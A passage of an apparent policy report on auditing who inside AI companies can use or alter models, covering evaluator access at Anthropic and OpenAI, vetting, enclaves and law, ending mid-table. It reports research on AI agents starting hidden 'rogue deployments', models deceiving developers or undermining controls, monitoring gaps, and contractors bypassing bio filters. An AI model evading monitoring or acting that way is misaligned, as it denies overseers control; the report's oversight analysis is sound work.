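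Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. In August, a judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Katsas wrote the opinion, as he had in Lee. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

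Neither side seems to have connected this dispute to inspections, so it is not evidence that AI companies would refuse government-approved auditors. But a company in a similar dispute could reasonably ask whether the Pentagon would also read the auditors' findings.

### Auditors without a government clearance

Most of an AI company's logs are commercial secrets, so Congress or a state could require audits of them without requiring clearances. Auditors could be approved in several other ways, but each gives somebody else the power to exclude them.

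A private investigation firm could check an auditor's criminal record, debts, past employers and the commercial ties that judges asked about in the copyright cases. This would probably take weeks rather than months, and foreigners could apply. But the investigators couldn't search intelligence files for contacts with foreign spies, and US law bars most private employers from using lie detectors. And if the AI company chooses the investigators, its chief executive gets the same veto over auditors that worried critics when the president had it.

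Professional licensing would move that veto to a regulator. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers the firms that audit listed companies and can fine or ban them. A similar board for AI could license auditors, publish its reasons for removing any of them, and let them keep working while they appealed. It would take years to set up and need staff who understood the systems.

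The accounting board's history also shows that licensing doesn't stop every leak. In 2015 one of its employees left for KPMG, a large accounting firm, and took a confidential list of the audits the board planned to inspect. Others later passed on more of these plans. KPMG staff used the information to improve their old paperwork, and the firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The board isn't safe from politics either. The Securities and Exchange Commission, whose members the president appoints, removed the board's chairman in 2021 and pushed out his permanent successor in 2025.

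An audit team could combine members with security clearances, who would examine the classified systems, and privately vetted members, who would examine the rest. A clearance suspension would then stop only part of the audit. But the cleared members couldn't tell their colleagues what they had seen, so the two groups would have trouble comparing evidence and might both miss someone who misused a model on both classified and unclassified systems.

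Auditors from several countries, each vetted by their own governments, would be harder for one president to remove. If an American, a Briton and a German examined the same company's access logs, the US government could suspend only the American's clearance. It could still refuse the others visas, and showing certain technology to a foreigner counts as an export under US rules and may need a licence. The company would also have to trust three governments not to use their auditors as spies, as the United States used some of the UN inspectors in Iraq. AI companies would probably resist this option most.

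### Whether only a government can do it

The usual reply is that only a government can investigate someone thoroughly and imprison her if she leaks. The point about investigation is mostly right, because a government can sometimes find out that a foreign intelligence service has recruited an auditor, and private investigators can't. Congress could narrow this gap without requiring clearances. US law already makes securities firms submit most employees' fingerprints for an FBI criminal record check, and a law on AI audits could require the same for auditors.

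The argument about prison is weaker. Trade-secret theft is a crime whether or not the thief has a clearance, and it carries up to ten years in prison, or 15 if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors charged the former Google employee under the trade-secret law. Laws against leaking defence secrets are tougher in some ways, but they would rarely cover the access logs of an ordinary commercial product. The Justice Department would still decide whom to prosecute, so even a privately vetted auditor might fear prosecution if the government wanted her to stop.

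Full government vetting matters most for people who could copy model weights, because foreign spies would try hardest to recruit them. An auditor of insider-misuse controls usually doesn't need access to the weights. Lawmakers could therefore require a clearance only for the few tasks that involve weights or classified systems, and let a licensing board approve auditors for the rest. If the president suspended an auditor's clearance, the law could require him to tell Congress within days and let the auditor finish reading the unclassified logs.

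## How outside evaluators get into AI companies today

AI companies already let in some outside evaluators, but the companies, not a government, choose them and negotiate the terms. As recently as December 2025, most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access, according to Brundage and colleagues. By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to let small teams of evaluators work in their offices. These teams mostly study the models, for example whether a model would deceive its developer, and do much less work on what the company's own staff could do with a model.

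### Testing models before release

Government institutes did some of the early testing. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested models before release and has voluntary agreements with their developers. In 2025 the US government refocused the center on national security, including possible back doors in adversaries' AI systems.

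In a few of these collaborations, the companies also shared internal documents and their models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators of all kinds rarely examined how a company was run or the controls that covered all its systems. There seems to be no public account of either institute checking who inside a company can use or alter a model.

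Private evaluators did similar work. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what advanced models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025, according to a progress report by METR (2025).

Apollo Research, which looks for models that secretly work against their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model just before release comes too late for some dangers, because the company may already have been using the model internally for a long time. The danger can also lie in the controls around the model, for example if the company's monitoring doesn't cover every copy in use. Apollo had an interest in arguing for more access, but its point about monitoring is sound. It applies to people as well as models, since an executive with something to hide would naturally use an unmonitored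 copy.

### Reading the unredacted reports

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of its models sabotaging people's work, and asked METR to review it. METR read the unredacted version and a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team that looks for faults in the company's safety work (METR 2025). Anthropic also answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. METR tried to mark the conclusions that depended on evidence the public could not see. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

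METR did the same for Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) thought that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, and gave readers a summary of the redactions. Anthropic argued in another report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, according to METR (2026). In an updated review, METR (2026) noted that Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions about that report and that much of its case rested on unpublished internal tests and monitoring.

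An outsider who reads the unredacted report can tell whether the company has cut something that would change the conclusion. But the company still decides what the report covers. If an executive were misusing a model, the report would leave that out, so checking the redactions would not reveal it.

### Four companies in one month

METR then tried to assess several companies at once. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their models were improving.

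METR examined whether AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own, could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running inside an AI company without any human's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

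Each company received a private report and approved what non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report, which the companies saw a week before publication but had no right to approve. METR considered this an improvement on earlier agreements, under which it had to submit some reports for approval.

The companies kept a lot of control in other ways. Any of them could have left the pilot before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have told the public. They could also redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR admitted leaving out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, because it depends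 on good relations with all of them.

An audit of insider controls would be seriously flawed if companies could withdraw without public disclosure. A company with embarrassing logs could drop out, and readers would see only the results of those that stayed. METR acknowledged that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability", and some companies might not have taken part without the option to withdraw.

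### Evaluators in the office

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work among their staff with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was talking to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It said it could not publish all the evidence about its safety work because some would help malicious people or competitors.

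Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and space in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026, in Ukrainian), the fullest press account of the terms, reports that the METR team can use about the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues.

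Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. This is a better arrangement than under Illinois law, where the developer both chooses and explains the redactions.

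Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound somewhat more independent than it is, because those inspectors work for the government and a bank can't dismiss them.

OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November, with four evaluators. The table is based on OpenAI's and the evaluators' descriptions.

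| Evaluator at OpenAI | Arrangement | What it will examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | The first of two planned assessments | Misbehaviour by models during OpenAI's largest training run of its kind |
| Transluce | Staff on site for six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation |
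| Goodfire | Researchers who study the inner workings of models | How models change during training |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists rules on a secure on-site environment, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Each evaluator gets the access its task requires, which may include source code, training data and monitoring systems. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of one set of OpenAI's tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions "scoped rules of access".

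This is much less than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but he praised the choice of evaluators and hoped the pilot would lead to more. He was less sure of Goodfire's independence. The main readers of its work will be OpenAI's researchers, and OpenAI had reportedly considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion.

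OpenAI's narrower access follows the need-to-know rule and probably protects its secrets better. Anthropic's broader access gives evaluators a better chance of finding something they weren't looking for. An auditor of insider controls could work with OpenAI's approach if her scope included every access log and permission list, but she couldn't follow evidence into a system outside that scope.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

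The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, which is reasonable when the subject is a model's behavior. But suppose a junior engineer tells an auditor that someone switched off the logging one weekend. The auditor can't prove it from the logs, because there are none for that weekend. If she asks the company to confirm the story, she may expose the engineer, so she would need the right to take it to the board or a regulator without asking the company first.

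### What the public learns

METR has also studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

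Anthropic's public statement was literally true, but without METR few people would have known how close it was to being false. A company could make the same kind of statement about its insider controls, such as saying that "fewer than ten" people can alter a model alone when the number is nine.

METR's public report on AI research and development at Anthropic had many redactions. In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic about them. The company refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information because the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

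The reason is plausible, since a rival could learn from how Anthropic uses AI in its research. But the letter did not offer to let the committee's members or a cleared adviser read the report under supervision, which would have protected the material from rivals almost as well. Outsiders have to trust METR, which has no way to show them that it is right.

### Whether anyone has examined controls on insiders

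None of these published assessments was designed to test whether an executive or engineer could secretly misuse a model. According to METR (2026), in the closest case, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

The monitoring in that exercise was for AI agents, but an executive who wanted to run a model in secret would, like an agent, need an account, computing time and a gap in the logs. An executive can also order someone to make an exception for him or put a friend in charge of the monitoring, and a test of the software alone would not reveal that. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, which also concerns the behaviour of models.

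The exercise is still relevant to the confidentiality objection. Anthropic showed an outsider part of its security architecture, which companies have the most reason to hide from an auditor of insider controls, and nobody seems to have reported a leak. But the exercise involved only one outsider, at a company that had suggested it, so it is weak evidence of how a reluctant company would behave.

### How risky each kind of access is

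Hurel and colleagues examined what could go wrong when a company lets in private evaluators, rather than government regulators. They wrote for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. The taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts, some from AI companies.

They use three levels of access that other researchers had proposed:

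| Level | What the evaluator gets |
|---|---|
| Black box | Can question the model and read its answers, with only basic documents |
| Grey box | Also sees some of the model's inner workings, may be able to retrain it on new data, and gets more detailed documents |
| White box | Has full access to the weights and training data, and to internal documents including the security architecture |

The third level, white-box access, covers both the security architecture and the model weights. An auditor of insider controls would need this level just to see the architecture, and a company could refuse by arguing that white-box access exposes the model. Negotiating access to each kind of material separately would be better.

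Hurel and colleagues' main result is a table of the kinds of access and the ways an attacker could exploit each one. They rate a risk high if the attack would be much harder without that access, medium if the access helps but is not the main means, and low if it contributes little. The table below shows part of theirs, with a dash where they did not consider the risk applicable.

| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting round its safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen login details | Access that outlasts the work |
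|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model questions | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading its inner workings | High | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing its inner workings | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| The computers that run it | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

Write access, which lets someone change the model's inner workings, ranks as the most dangerous kind of access overall. Someone who has it can remove the model's safeguards or plant a back door, and the change affects everyone who uses the model afterwards, whereas tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards affects only one conversation.

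An auditor would usually not need write access. The exception is a live test, in which she tries to alter a model with one approval when the rules require two. If her attempt succeeded, she would have write access to the company's product. The company could avoid this by putting a small, worthless model behind the same controls and letting her try to alter that.

The ratings, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, come from expert judgement informed by research and public incidents, not from counts of real leaks. They cover access to models, data and computers but not staff interviews or lists of who approved what. The closest entry covers the computers that run the model, where the experts were most concerned about stolen login details and about access that is hard to detect and revoke.

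### The recommended safeguards

For each risk, Hurel and colleagues suggest technical measures, procedures and contract terms. The technical measures include physical security keys, restricted connections to the model, and logins that expire automatically. The procedures include vetting the evaluators, recording their sessions, and closing their accounts when they finish. Contracts would require evaluators to destroy data and report breaches. Evaluators would also have to pass an assessment of their own security before starting work.

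In the older cases, automatic expiry would have ended the access to secret programs that defense auditors kept long after they needed it, and a check of the auditors' offices might have found the badly kept safes. Recording the evaluator's sessions is more awkward, because in an insider audit the recordings would show the company whom the evaluator suspected. An outside security firm could hold the recordings and release them only if it suspected a leak.

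Meta's loss of its LLaMA weights in 2023 is still the clearest example of a leak after a company shared a model with outsiders. Hurel and colleagues blame human and technical errors and inadequate protection. In the two later supplier cases they describe, someone stole access tokens from a chatbot company, and an Anthropic contractor left a folder open. Business Insider, which found the folder, reported no evidence that anyone had misused its contents.

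Evaluators' own systems can be breached, which is a reason to keep the evidence off them. In 2026 Hugging Face, now in talks to evaluate Anthropic, suffered a breach involving OpenAI's agents, though it did not leak an AI company's secrets.

There seems to be no public case of METR, Apollo or a government institute leaking a company's secrets. This is only moderately reassuring because, as Hurel and colleagues point out, AI companies disclose few incidents and no general system exists for reporting them. The office-based arrangements are also only weeks old.

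### Four levels of assurance

The depth of access limits what an audit can establish. Brundage and colleagues give cost estimates for their four levels but describe the estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Estimated cost | What auditors could catch | What could still escape them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in the documents | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
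| Moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked results in the areas they sample | "Shadow" systems and sophisticated fraud |
| High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden jobs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

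At the third level, auditors would track how the company used its computing power and look for training runs above an agreed size. That might catch an executive who secretly trained a new model, but it would probably miss one who secretly used an existing model, because answering questions takes far less computing power than training. Brundage and colleagues don't expect auditors to detect small hidden jobs, or copies of a model with the safeguards removed, until the fourth level.

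Secret use by someone who can falsify the records is among the hardest things to detect. A lower-level audit could still catch a less careful insider from accurate logs. It could also establish how many people were able to falsify the logs, which may be its most useful finding.

METR's work at Anthropic probably comes closest to the second level, since the team has broad access and can interview staff. The third level would require auditors who have the authority to examine anything, stay for years, and are paid by someone other than the company. Brundage and colleagues thought the third level might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

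Outside evaluations of AI companies protect secrets with methods used in company mergers. When two competitors plan to merge, each may want to see the other's prices and contracts, but they could misuse the information if the deal collapsed. To prevent this, they put the information in a "clean room", which is a physically separate place or an isolated computer system. Only a "clean team" may enter, and its members stay out of business decisions that the information could influence. An AI company could use a clean team to reassure itself that its auditors weren't also advising a rival.

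Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices it issues. The company could share the most sensitive material with only part of the team, under a stricter non-disclosure agreement, or have an AI system summarise it so that no outsider sees the original. They mention security clearances only for the fourth level, where auditors might need national security information.

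Some of these ideas conflict. Brundage and colleagues want to stop the company from observing the auditors' tests, which is difficult if the auditors use laptops the company monitors. METR's staff at Anthropic work on Anthropic's equipment. This might matter little for tests of a model, but an auditor investigating an executive would need a computer that the executive's staff could not read. A summary by the company's AI system would be a poor substitute for the logs, because the executive might be able to alter the system.

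Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about whatever it withheld, as financial auditors do. This would let a private auditor apply some of the pressure that a judge applied to OpenAI in the copyright cases.

### Secure enclaves

With a secure enclave, an auditor could get an answer from secret records without reading them. An enclave is a protected part of a computer, which runs agreed code on data that the computer's operator can't read or copy. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a company changed a model with only one approval. The work might go like this:

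1. The company and the auditor agree on a short program that counts changes with fewer than two approvals. Both read its code and compute its digital fingerprint.
2. The company loads the program into the enclave. The processor encrypts the memory there, so even the company's administrators can't look inside while it runs.
3. The processor computes the fingerprint of the loaded program and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer built in. The auditor checks the signature and compares the fingerprints, to make sure that nobody has swapped the program.
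4. The company sends in its approval records in encrypted form, and only the enclave can decrypt them. The auditor can send in secret data too, such as the dates she is interested in.
5. The program releases only the result they agreed on, for example that 14 of 2,310 changes had a single approval.

The company keeps its records private, and the auditor doesn't have to reveal which dates she suspects. None of the earlier reading rooms offered that second protection. The CIA could find out what the Senate staff had opened, and OpenAI could see which extracts the newspapers' experts wanted to take away.

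OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested its PySyft system with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. The test used enclaves in Nvidia's H100 chips so that each side could protect its material from the other. Brundage and colleagues report that so far this approach has worked only on small systems that were not in production.

Enclaves seem best suited to protecting model weights. In an enclave, an evaluator could run secret test questions on a secret model without either side seeing the other's material.

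Enclaves are much weaker against a dishonest company because they process whatever records the company supplies. If someone has deleted a weekend's entries, the count will be precise but wrong. Huawei's inspectors had a similar problem when the company sent them only part of its source code. An AI company could reduce this problem by having a separate system sign and number each log entry as the event happens, which would make later deletions visible. The auditor would still have to check that every computer sent its entries to that system.

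An auditor using an enclave also learns only the answers to questions someone has thought to ask. If she read the logs herself, she might notice that one account is always active at 3 a.m., but a program that counts approvals would not show her this. If she could run unlimited programs, she could piece together the secret records from the results, so the two sides would need to limit how many she runs.

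Finally, researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from hardware enclaves made by several manufacturers, sometimes by tampering with the machine itself. An AI company would normally keep the machine in its own building, so a neutral data centre would be safer when the auditor's questions are sensitive.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and test how well they withstand attacks. Developers who sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice also commit to giving independent external evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internal components and to versions without safeguards.

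The code does not define appropriate access, as Hurel and colleagues point out, so a developer and an evaluator could each interpret it in their own favour. It also covers evaluations of models, not audits of who can access them. The Commission has stronger powers of access, which come with a duty of confidentiality.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and how they use outside assessors, but it does not require them to hire any. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Brundage and colleagues judge that the two laws fully cover information security but only partly cover deliberate misuse.

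Neither law gives an outside auditor a right to enter a company, so Illinois could be the first state to require a yearly audit. Until the Illinois audits begin in January 2028, a developer can obey all three state laws without showing outsiders which people can use or change its models.

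## What the cases share and how they bear on each objection

An audit of who can use an AI model would have to borrow its rules, and the earlier cases offer very different ones. The table compares six of those cases with the access that AI companies give evaluators today.

| | Security inspections of contractors | Audits of secret programs | Senate study of the CIA | Huawei centre | Enrichment plants | OpenAI copyright cases | AI evaluators today |
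|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose secrets | Mostly the government's | Mostly the government's | The CIA's | Huawei's | The plant owner's | OpenAI's | The AI company's |
| Who chooses and vets the inspectors | Government | Government | The committee chose, the government vetted | Huawei employed, the government vetted | The IAEA proposes, the country may refuse | Opponents choose, within the court's rules | The AI company |
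| Who runs the room | Contractor | Contractor, or the auditors themselves | CIA | Huawei | Plant operator | OpenAI | The AI company |
| What may leave it | Findings, for a government database | Secret papers, for the auditors' safes | Papers the CIA has checked | Details of flaws, for officials, operators and Huawei | Measurements and samples | Notes and short extracts, and later one whole dataset | Whatever the contract allows |
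| What the public gets | Totals without names | Normally nothing | A redacted summary | A yearly report with counts and a verdict | Conclusions about groups of countries | Court filings, partly blacked out | Reports with redactions |
| Known leaks | None reported | None confirmed, but poor records | Staff took out one document unchecked | No code, but three reports reached Huawei early | No designs, but confidential reports reached the press | None reported | None by the main evaluators, but outsiders used a contractor's login |
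| Known misses | Over 60% of required inspections | Some entire contracts | Documents the CIA held back or withdrew | Part of the code, for about seven years | Iraq's secret program | Search tools that OpenAI allegedly had | Misuse by executives, which nobody has tested for |
| Penalty for refusal | Loss of clearance and new contracts | Government can reject unsupported costs | Subpoena | Exclusion from British networks | Referral to the IAEA's Board, then the Security Council | Punishment by the court | Little beyond bad publicity |

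The table has no column for the 2025 clearance suspensions because they were not an inspection. They are relevant to the second row because a president can remove inspectors overnight if their work requires a government clearance.

In the public record, the inspectors missed far more than they leaked. That record somewhat understates the leaks, because careful copying leaves no trace, while gaps in the evidence tend to be discovered eventually. Many of the misses, from Huawei's missing code to Iraq's hidden program, happened because the inspectors could examine only what somebody else chose to show them.

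### Who owns the secrets

In the two defense cases, the government owns most of the secrets and employs the inspector. If an inspector loses a secret document, the government suffers the harm, so it can decide whether the inspection is worth the risk. The contractor has little standing to object.

Huawei, the enrichment companies and OpenAI owned the secrets that outsiders came to see, so a leak would have hurt them and not the people who sent the inspectors. This gave them more reason to withhold information, and outside pressure made them open up: access to the British market for Huawei, a treaty for the enrichment plants and a judge for OpenAI. They got protections in return. Huawei could argue that a passage was commercially sensitive, a country can turn down an inspector, and OpenAI could contest a request for copies.

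The CIA falls between the two groups. It controlled the papers and had the most to lose from their release, but it belonged to the same government as the committee.

The clean record of the defense inspections does not show that a government would guard a private company's secrets as carefully as its own, so an AI company, which would be in Huawei's position, can reasonably discount it. The auditors of secret programs were careless even with the government's secrets. Huawei and OpenAI are better evidence, because both would have had strong reason to complain about a leak and apparently neither ever did.

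AI companies differ from Huawei in one important way. They own the secrets, but hardly anything happens to them if they refuse an audit.

### Model weights

An auditor needs almost no access to a model's weights to check a company's access controls. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists the evidence on insider threats that companies should give regulators, such as roughly how many people can retrain a model, reach its weights or use versions with weaker safeguards. An auditor can check all of this evidence without opening the files that hold the weights.

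The auditor needs to compare the fingerprint of the approved model with that of the model in service. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on secret tampering with AI models, recommends repeating this check at intervals, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. The check doesn't work during training, because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed fingerprint to compare. Someone could also change the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, without changing the weights, so the auditor would want a fingerprint of those instructions too.

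A company can lose control of a model without losing the weights. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to about 40 companies, for security work. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online chat were using it the same day. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the contractor did evaluation work, which makes this the closest known case to a leak through an outside evaluator. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems.

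The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* may describe the same episode. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key also gave them access to Mythos without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic closed the gap within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the weights.

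Companies can fairly cite this as a reason to distrust outsiders. But those contractors needed a working connection to Anthropic's models to do their jobs. An auditor of access controls doesn't need one, because she can read the list of people who may use Mythos without being able to use it herself.

The objection about weights therefore mostly fails for this kind of audit. It would be much stronger if the auditor had to examine the model itself for tampering, which is riskier and might justify the effort of using a secure enclave.

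### Security architecture

The companies have a stronger case here, because a good audit produces a list of the places where the controls fail. Delaney and colleagues warn that a malicious insider could exploit details of how a company grants access and how it vets and monitors staff. They note that, for the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of accidentally exposing evaluation results as high.

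The Mythos episode shows how little an intruder may need. The group used a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release, partly by guessing its location from information about where Anthropic usually put its models. Hackers had earlier taken that information from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models.

Delaney and colleagues would put the material on insiders in a confidential annex for the regulator. This would keep it from the public, but the regulator would hold an annex from every large developer, so a thief could steal them all in one break-in. The Pentagon's inspectors already have this problem with their fortnightly spreadsheet of open vulnerabilities.

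It would be safer to keep the full list of weaknesses at the company in an enclosure that both the company and the auditor seal, as the IAEA does with drawings of enrichment plants. The regulator would get the number of open weaknesses, how serious they are and when the company must fix them. If a weakness implicates senior managers, however, the auditor should take the record of it off the site and give it to the board or the regulator, because a seal only shows tampering after it has happened.

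The list of weaknesses also loses most of its value to a thief once the company has fixed them. An auditor could report each weakness to the company as she finds it and publish her conclusion after the repairs. She would need a deadline, or the company could put off publication by never finishing the repairs.

Keeping the gaps in monitoring secret protects a company less than it seems to when the suspect is a senior executive. Banerjee and Aarne point out that top executives can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Such an executive can already find out what the monitoring misses, so withholding a list of the gaps from an auditor would mainly hinder someone who might stop him.

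Other people would still want to steal a full list of weaknesses. That risk justifies strict handling of the list, but not refusing the audit. Companies already show outsiders some of this material. OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute the unpublished design of a monitoring system that is part of its models' safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

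### Trade secrets

Few people can do this work, so the same firm would probably audit several rival companies, just as METR already evaluates several. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the concern that information could leak from one company to another through a shared auditor.

The need-to-know rule would keep the auditor away from the most valuable secrets, the training methods and data pipelines that Hurel and colleagues describe as the blueprint for rebuilding a model.

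But the logs contain trade secrets of their own. They show the names of unannounced projects, how many people work on each and how much computing time each one uses. The computing time would give a rival a good idea of how large the next model will be. The auditor needs it too, because she checks for secret use by comparing the time used by declared projects with the total.

To limit what leaves the site, an auditor could read the meters there and take away only a percentage, such as the share of computing time that doesn't belong to any declared project. The company could also replace project names with numbers. The auditor would still remember roughly how much computing time the company used in total, so her firm should not send her to a competitor the following month.

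Brundage and colleagues propose a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction. An audit firm could apply the same idea internally by using a separate team for each company. It could also borrow the test for commercial ties from the copyright cases. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind says it already checks its outside testers for such ties. Separate teams need more people, though, and few are available.

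No rule will stop an auditor from learning from her work. If one company logs its administrators' actions well, she will expect something similar at the next. Companies should probably accept this, because they gain from it as often as they lose. She draws on ordinary professional knowledge when she advises a client to log administrators' actions, but she would be leaking a rival's plans if she mentioned that it starts a huge training run in March.

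This is the most familiar of the objection's three parts. Accountants and lawyers routinely work for competing clients under rules like these, but the computing figures need unusual care.

### Auditing one rule

Suppose a company forbids everyone, including the chief executive, to run an unrestricted model without a second person's approval and a log entry. An unrestricted model is a version without the safeguards that make the public one refuse dangerous requests. Developers keep such versions for testing.

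Some people already recommend something close to this. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* calls for securing such models even against senior executives. Anthropic's scaling policy, its published plan for managing dangerous models, recommends that the industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), a survey of AI companies, at least two companies said they give staff only temporary access to unrestricted models, for research. At least one said it logs all internal use and keeps the records for 30 days or more.

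The auditor first reads the written rule and asks for a list of every unrestricted model the company has. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company can pass an audit on its best-behaved system while running a riskier one elsewhere, so the list should include old and experimental versions. She then reads the list of accounts that can start any of these models, which should include administrators who could bypass the approval screen.

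She also checks who may approve a request. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their own models, describes a scenario where an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the newest model. Any two of them could satisfy the rule by approving each other's sessions. Requests from the chief executive should therefore go to someone he can't dismiss, such as a person the board has appointed.

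Next she tests the rule. The company puts a small, harmless model behind the same controls, and she tries to:

1. start it without approval
2. approve her own request from a second account
3. start it from an account with the chief executive's permissions, again without approval
4. start it on a machine outside the usual system
5. delete the log entry of an approved session.

All five attempts should fail, and each should leave a record that the security team notices.

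The auditor then examines the real log. A program can search every entry for sessions that no one approved or that the requester approved. To find out whether the approver knew what he was approving, or whether the session matched its stated purpose, she has to read the records and question people. This is slow, so she does it for a random sample.

*Chance of finding at least one breach = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

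If 1% of sessions break the rule, each record an auditor checks has a 99% chance of being clean. The chance that 50 records are all clean is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so she has about a 39% chance of catching a breach. With 300 records, the chance rises to about 95%.

| Sessions that break the rule | 50 records | 300 records | 3,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
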